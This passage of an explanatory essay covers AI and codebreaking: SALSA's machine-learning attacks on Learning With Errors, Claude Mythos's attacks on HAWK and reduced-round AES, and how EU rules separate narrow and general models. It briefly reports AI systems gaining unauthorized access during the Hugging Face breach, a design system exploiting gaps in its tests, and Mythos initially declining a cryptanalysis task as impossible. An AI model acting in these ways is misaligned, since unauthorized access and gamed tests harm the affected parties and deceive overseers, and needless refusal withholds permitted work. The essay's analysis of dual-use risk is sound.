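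Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. According to Fortune (2026), the models were trying to do well on the test and had no malicious intent. Instrumental convergence predicts intermediate aims such as gaining unauthorized access. But these models were already working on a hacking task, so the breach is weaker evidence of what an agent would do if its task were to prove a theorem.

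There are no well-known reports of a specialised scientific system doing anything similar. This is weak evidence of safety, because far fewer people use these systems and hardly anyone monitors them for misbehaviour. The way they are built is a better reason for confidence, because it limits what they can produce. The amplitude transformer can only output whole numbers, and when Urania exploited gaps in its tests, it produced only useless designs.

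### Mathematics that breaks codes

Encryption depends on problems that are hard to solve without a secret key. RSA, a widely used method, relies on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a very large number. A fast way to factor large numbers would be a great achievement in number theory, but it would also let criminals read other people's bank details.

A large quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly, so cryptographers have been developing replacements. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published standards that rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One of them, Kyber, now officially called ML-KEM, is based on a problem called Learning With Errors (LWE). The secret is a list of numbers **s**. An attacker sees many random lists **a**, each with a number b calculated from

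b = **a** · **s** + e (mod q)

where e is a small random error and "mod q" means that only the remainder after division by q is kept. Suppose q is 100, the secret is (1, 0, 1, 0) and **a** is (12, 45, 93, 7). Then **a** · **s** is 12 + 93 = 105, which leaves 5. With an error of 2, the attacker sees b = 7.

The problem is hard because it combines errors with remainders. An attacker could find the secret with school algebra if there were no errors, and could average out the errors with ordinary statistics if there were no remainders.

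In *SALSA*, Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict b from **a** for one fixed secret. *NoMod* (2025), which presents another attack on the same family of problems, describes SALSA as the first complete machine-learning attack on LWE. François Charton worked on both SALSA and the first amplitude transformer, which are about equally narrow.

A network can predict b better than chance only if it has learned something about the secret. In later versions of SALSA, the attacker works out each entry of the secret by changing the matching entry of **a** and comparing the network's predictions before and after. In the example above, adding 50 to the first entry of **a** changes the remainder from 5 to 55, because the first entry of the secret is 1. Adding 50 to the second entry leaves the remainder at 5, because the second entry of the secret is 0.

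Attackers can also check a guess at **s** by subtracting **a** · **s** from b. This leaves only the small errors if the guess is right, but values spread over the whole range from 0 to q if it is wrong. For q = 251, the typical spread is about 3 for a correct guess and 72 for a wrong one. The network, unlike the amplitude transformer, can therefore be useful even if it is wrong most of the time.

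### How far SALSA got

The first version of the attack could recover only secrets with up to 128 entries, of which three were 1 and the rest 0. There are at most 341,376 such secrets, so a laptop could try them all. The attack also needed millions of intercepted samples that used the same secret, which is unrealistic.

Later versions started with about four samples for each entry of the secret. They combined these into millions of new ones and used an older technique, lattice reduction, to make many of the numbers in **a** smaller before training. *SALSA FRESCA* (Stevens, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) recovered some secrets with 1,024 entries. That is the smallest size used in practice for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

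The most recent results are from Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*. They trained the network on the same examples many times and used a better method to find the easier part of the secret. The table gives, for each method, the largest number of 1s in any secret it recovered. "Cool and Cruel" is a rival attack that doesn't use machine learning. A dash means the paper gives no result.

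| Entries in the secret | q (approximate) | 2026 method | Earlier SALSA versions | Cool and Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹² | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| 256 | 2²⁰ | 70 | 33 | – |
| 512 | 2²⁸ | 12 | – | 12 |
| 512 | 2⁴¹ | 75 | 63 | 60 |

The attack does much better when q is large, because lattice reduction is then more effective. These figures are also best cases. In the last row, the method should recover about 63 per cent of secrets with 75 ones, up from 7 per cent for an earlier version.

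Kyber is a hard target because its q is only 3,329, or about 2¹², and most entries of its secrets aren't zero. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks using Kyber's actual q and dimensions but made the secrets artificially sparse. The SALSA and Cool and Cruel attacks recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours. In the smallest version of Kyber, each of the 512 entries is zero with probability 20/64, so a real secret has about 352 nonzero entries, far more than any secret recovered in the SALSA papers.

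The attack also requires a lot of computing. Training one network takes about five days on a single chip, but Alfarano and colleagues used about 42 million hours of processor time to prepare their data, most of it for one very large dataset.

SALSA's developers argue that it is better to find weaknesses before the new encryption systems are widely used. This seems right, since the people with the most to learn from SALSA are designers of homomorphic encryption, who favor sparse secrets because they speed up calculations. But if a future version could recover ordinary Kyber secrets, thieves could use it too. Being narrow wouldn't make it any safer, because its only output would be the key.

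### General models as codebreakers

General models have recently done more than SALSA to weaken proposed encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks by Claude Mythos Preview, a general model with restricted access. One was on HAWK, a lattice-based method for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a NIST standard. Mythos found the attack in about 60 hours, using $100,000 of computing. It cut the expected work of breaking the smallest keys from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers could restore its security by doubling the key size, but much of the method's appeal was its small keys.

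The researcher who supervised this work wasn't an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly helped with project management. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, points out that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The author thinks HAWK is now very unlikely to become a standard.

The HAWK attack depends on a symmetry of a particular lattice. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could attack HAWK, but nobody knew whether an efficient method existed. The discovery is both pure mathematics and an attack, so a company couldn't easily allow its model to do one and forbid the other.

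The second attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher for protecting data with a shared key. Mythos sped up the best known attack on a weakened version, which has seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still far from practical, since the attacker would first have to get 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted under the same key. Cryptography Engineering describes the improvement as a small step. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to check the AES attack, whereas the HAWK attack could be tested by running it on a weaker version of HAWK.

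Mythos at first declined to look for the AES attack because it considered progress impossible, and the researcher had to keep urging it on. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) identifies this as a common weakness of language models, which give up too early on approaches that the literature describes as unworkable and stall on serious cryptanalysis unless a suitable harness keeps them going.

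Other general models can break codes. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests them on schemes taken mostly from NIST competitions. In *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) quotes results for five models, which broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the schemes that already had practical attacks, and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes that had none. The models may have read about some of the known attacks in training, so the new attacks are better evidence of ability.

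On 30 November Anthropic released four more papers, which reported results from unreleased Claude models. One gives a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The result doesn't affect RSA. Rumours that AI had broken ordinary encryption had spread over the preceding days, and Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, reports that Elon Musk repeated one about RSA.

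The new method doesn't threaten the lattice standards in practice either, because it beats older methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. A group of 21 cryptographers estimated that the number of quantum operations needed to break today's encryption this way has at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). But the group expects the method to improve. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* adds that nobody knows whether improvements could ever make an attack on the real standards feasible.

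Anthropic said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) that the result lowers its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose extra symmetry keeps keys small. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that structure. The same models therefore helped both attackers and defenders. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because nothing else would make it more trustworthy. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin was more worried that later technology would exploit the weakness.

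SALSA and Claude attacked different problems, so their results don't show which is better at codebreaking. But SALSA can only carry out an attack that people designed, while Claude found new attacks. For now, a criminal would gain more from a general model than from any published version of SALSA.

The company that runs a general model can also control who uses it. Anthropic limited Mythos to vetted organisations and showed the model's attack on HAWK to HAWK's designers before publishing the attack. By contrast, Wenger and colleagues published the code for their 2024 attacks, and a program like SALSA can't refuse a request. A company loses this control over a general model when it publishes the model's weights, as the developer of one of the five models tested on CryptanalysisBench had done.

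### Where the rules draw the line

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines also give examples of models that don't qualify even with 10²⁴ calculations because they can do only one job, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or video games, or simulating the weather or other physical systems. Above 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk.

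By this test, the amplitude transformer, AlphaFold and SALSA are not general-purpose models. Five days on one chip of the kind SALSA's developers used comes to at most about 5 × 10¹⁹ calculations, roughly 1/2,000 of the threshold, and SALSA's network outputs only a number. A version of SALSA that broke Kyber would still fall outside these rules, although using it to steal data would be a crime under other laws. The Act also exempts AI built solely for scientific research.

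Proposals to ban superintelligence exempt narrow systems mostly by definition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, since signed by many scientists, calling for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that does only one task doesn't fit that description, even if the task is dangerous. Aguirre's scheme also places lighter restrictions on narrow systems, except for its cap on computation.

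These lines match the risk of unwanted actions reasonably well. The systems that caused the incidents at OpenAI were large general models, and a network that outputs one number could not have done the same. The lines match the risk less well for modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a laboratory that retrains another company's general model normally takes on the provider's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The fine-tuning that made GPT-4o broadly hostile would be far below that limit.

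Under the guidelines, whether a model is general-purpose also does not depend on how autonomous it is. Regulators can consider autonomy later, when they judge whether a model poses a systemic risk. But much of a research agent's autonomy comes from its harness, which a physics group may write itself.

A tool's breadth is a poor guide to its potential for misuse. Biological design tools, which propose new proteins or genetic sequences, are the narrow scientific systems that cause the most concern, because someone might use one to make a toxin or virus more dangerous. This is why Aguirre made an exception for virology, and his reasoning would also apply to a version of SALSA that worked on real cryptographic keys. It wouldn't apply to an amplitude transformer, although both systems are small transformers that do arithmetic. A rule that separated them would have to be based on what people could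 do with the output.

Such a rule would be difficult to write for mathematics, because nobody can tell in advance which theorem will weaken a cipher. Cryptographers can still prepare. The group that reviewed Anthropic's lattice result recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme. These measures help whether the attack comes from a person, a specialised network or a general agent, but they can't protect old messages. Martin (2026) notes in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that some of the encrypted data collected today could still do damage if someone decrypts it in ten years.
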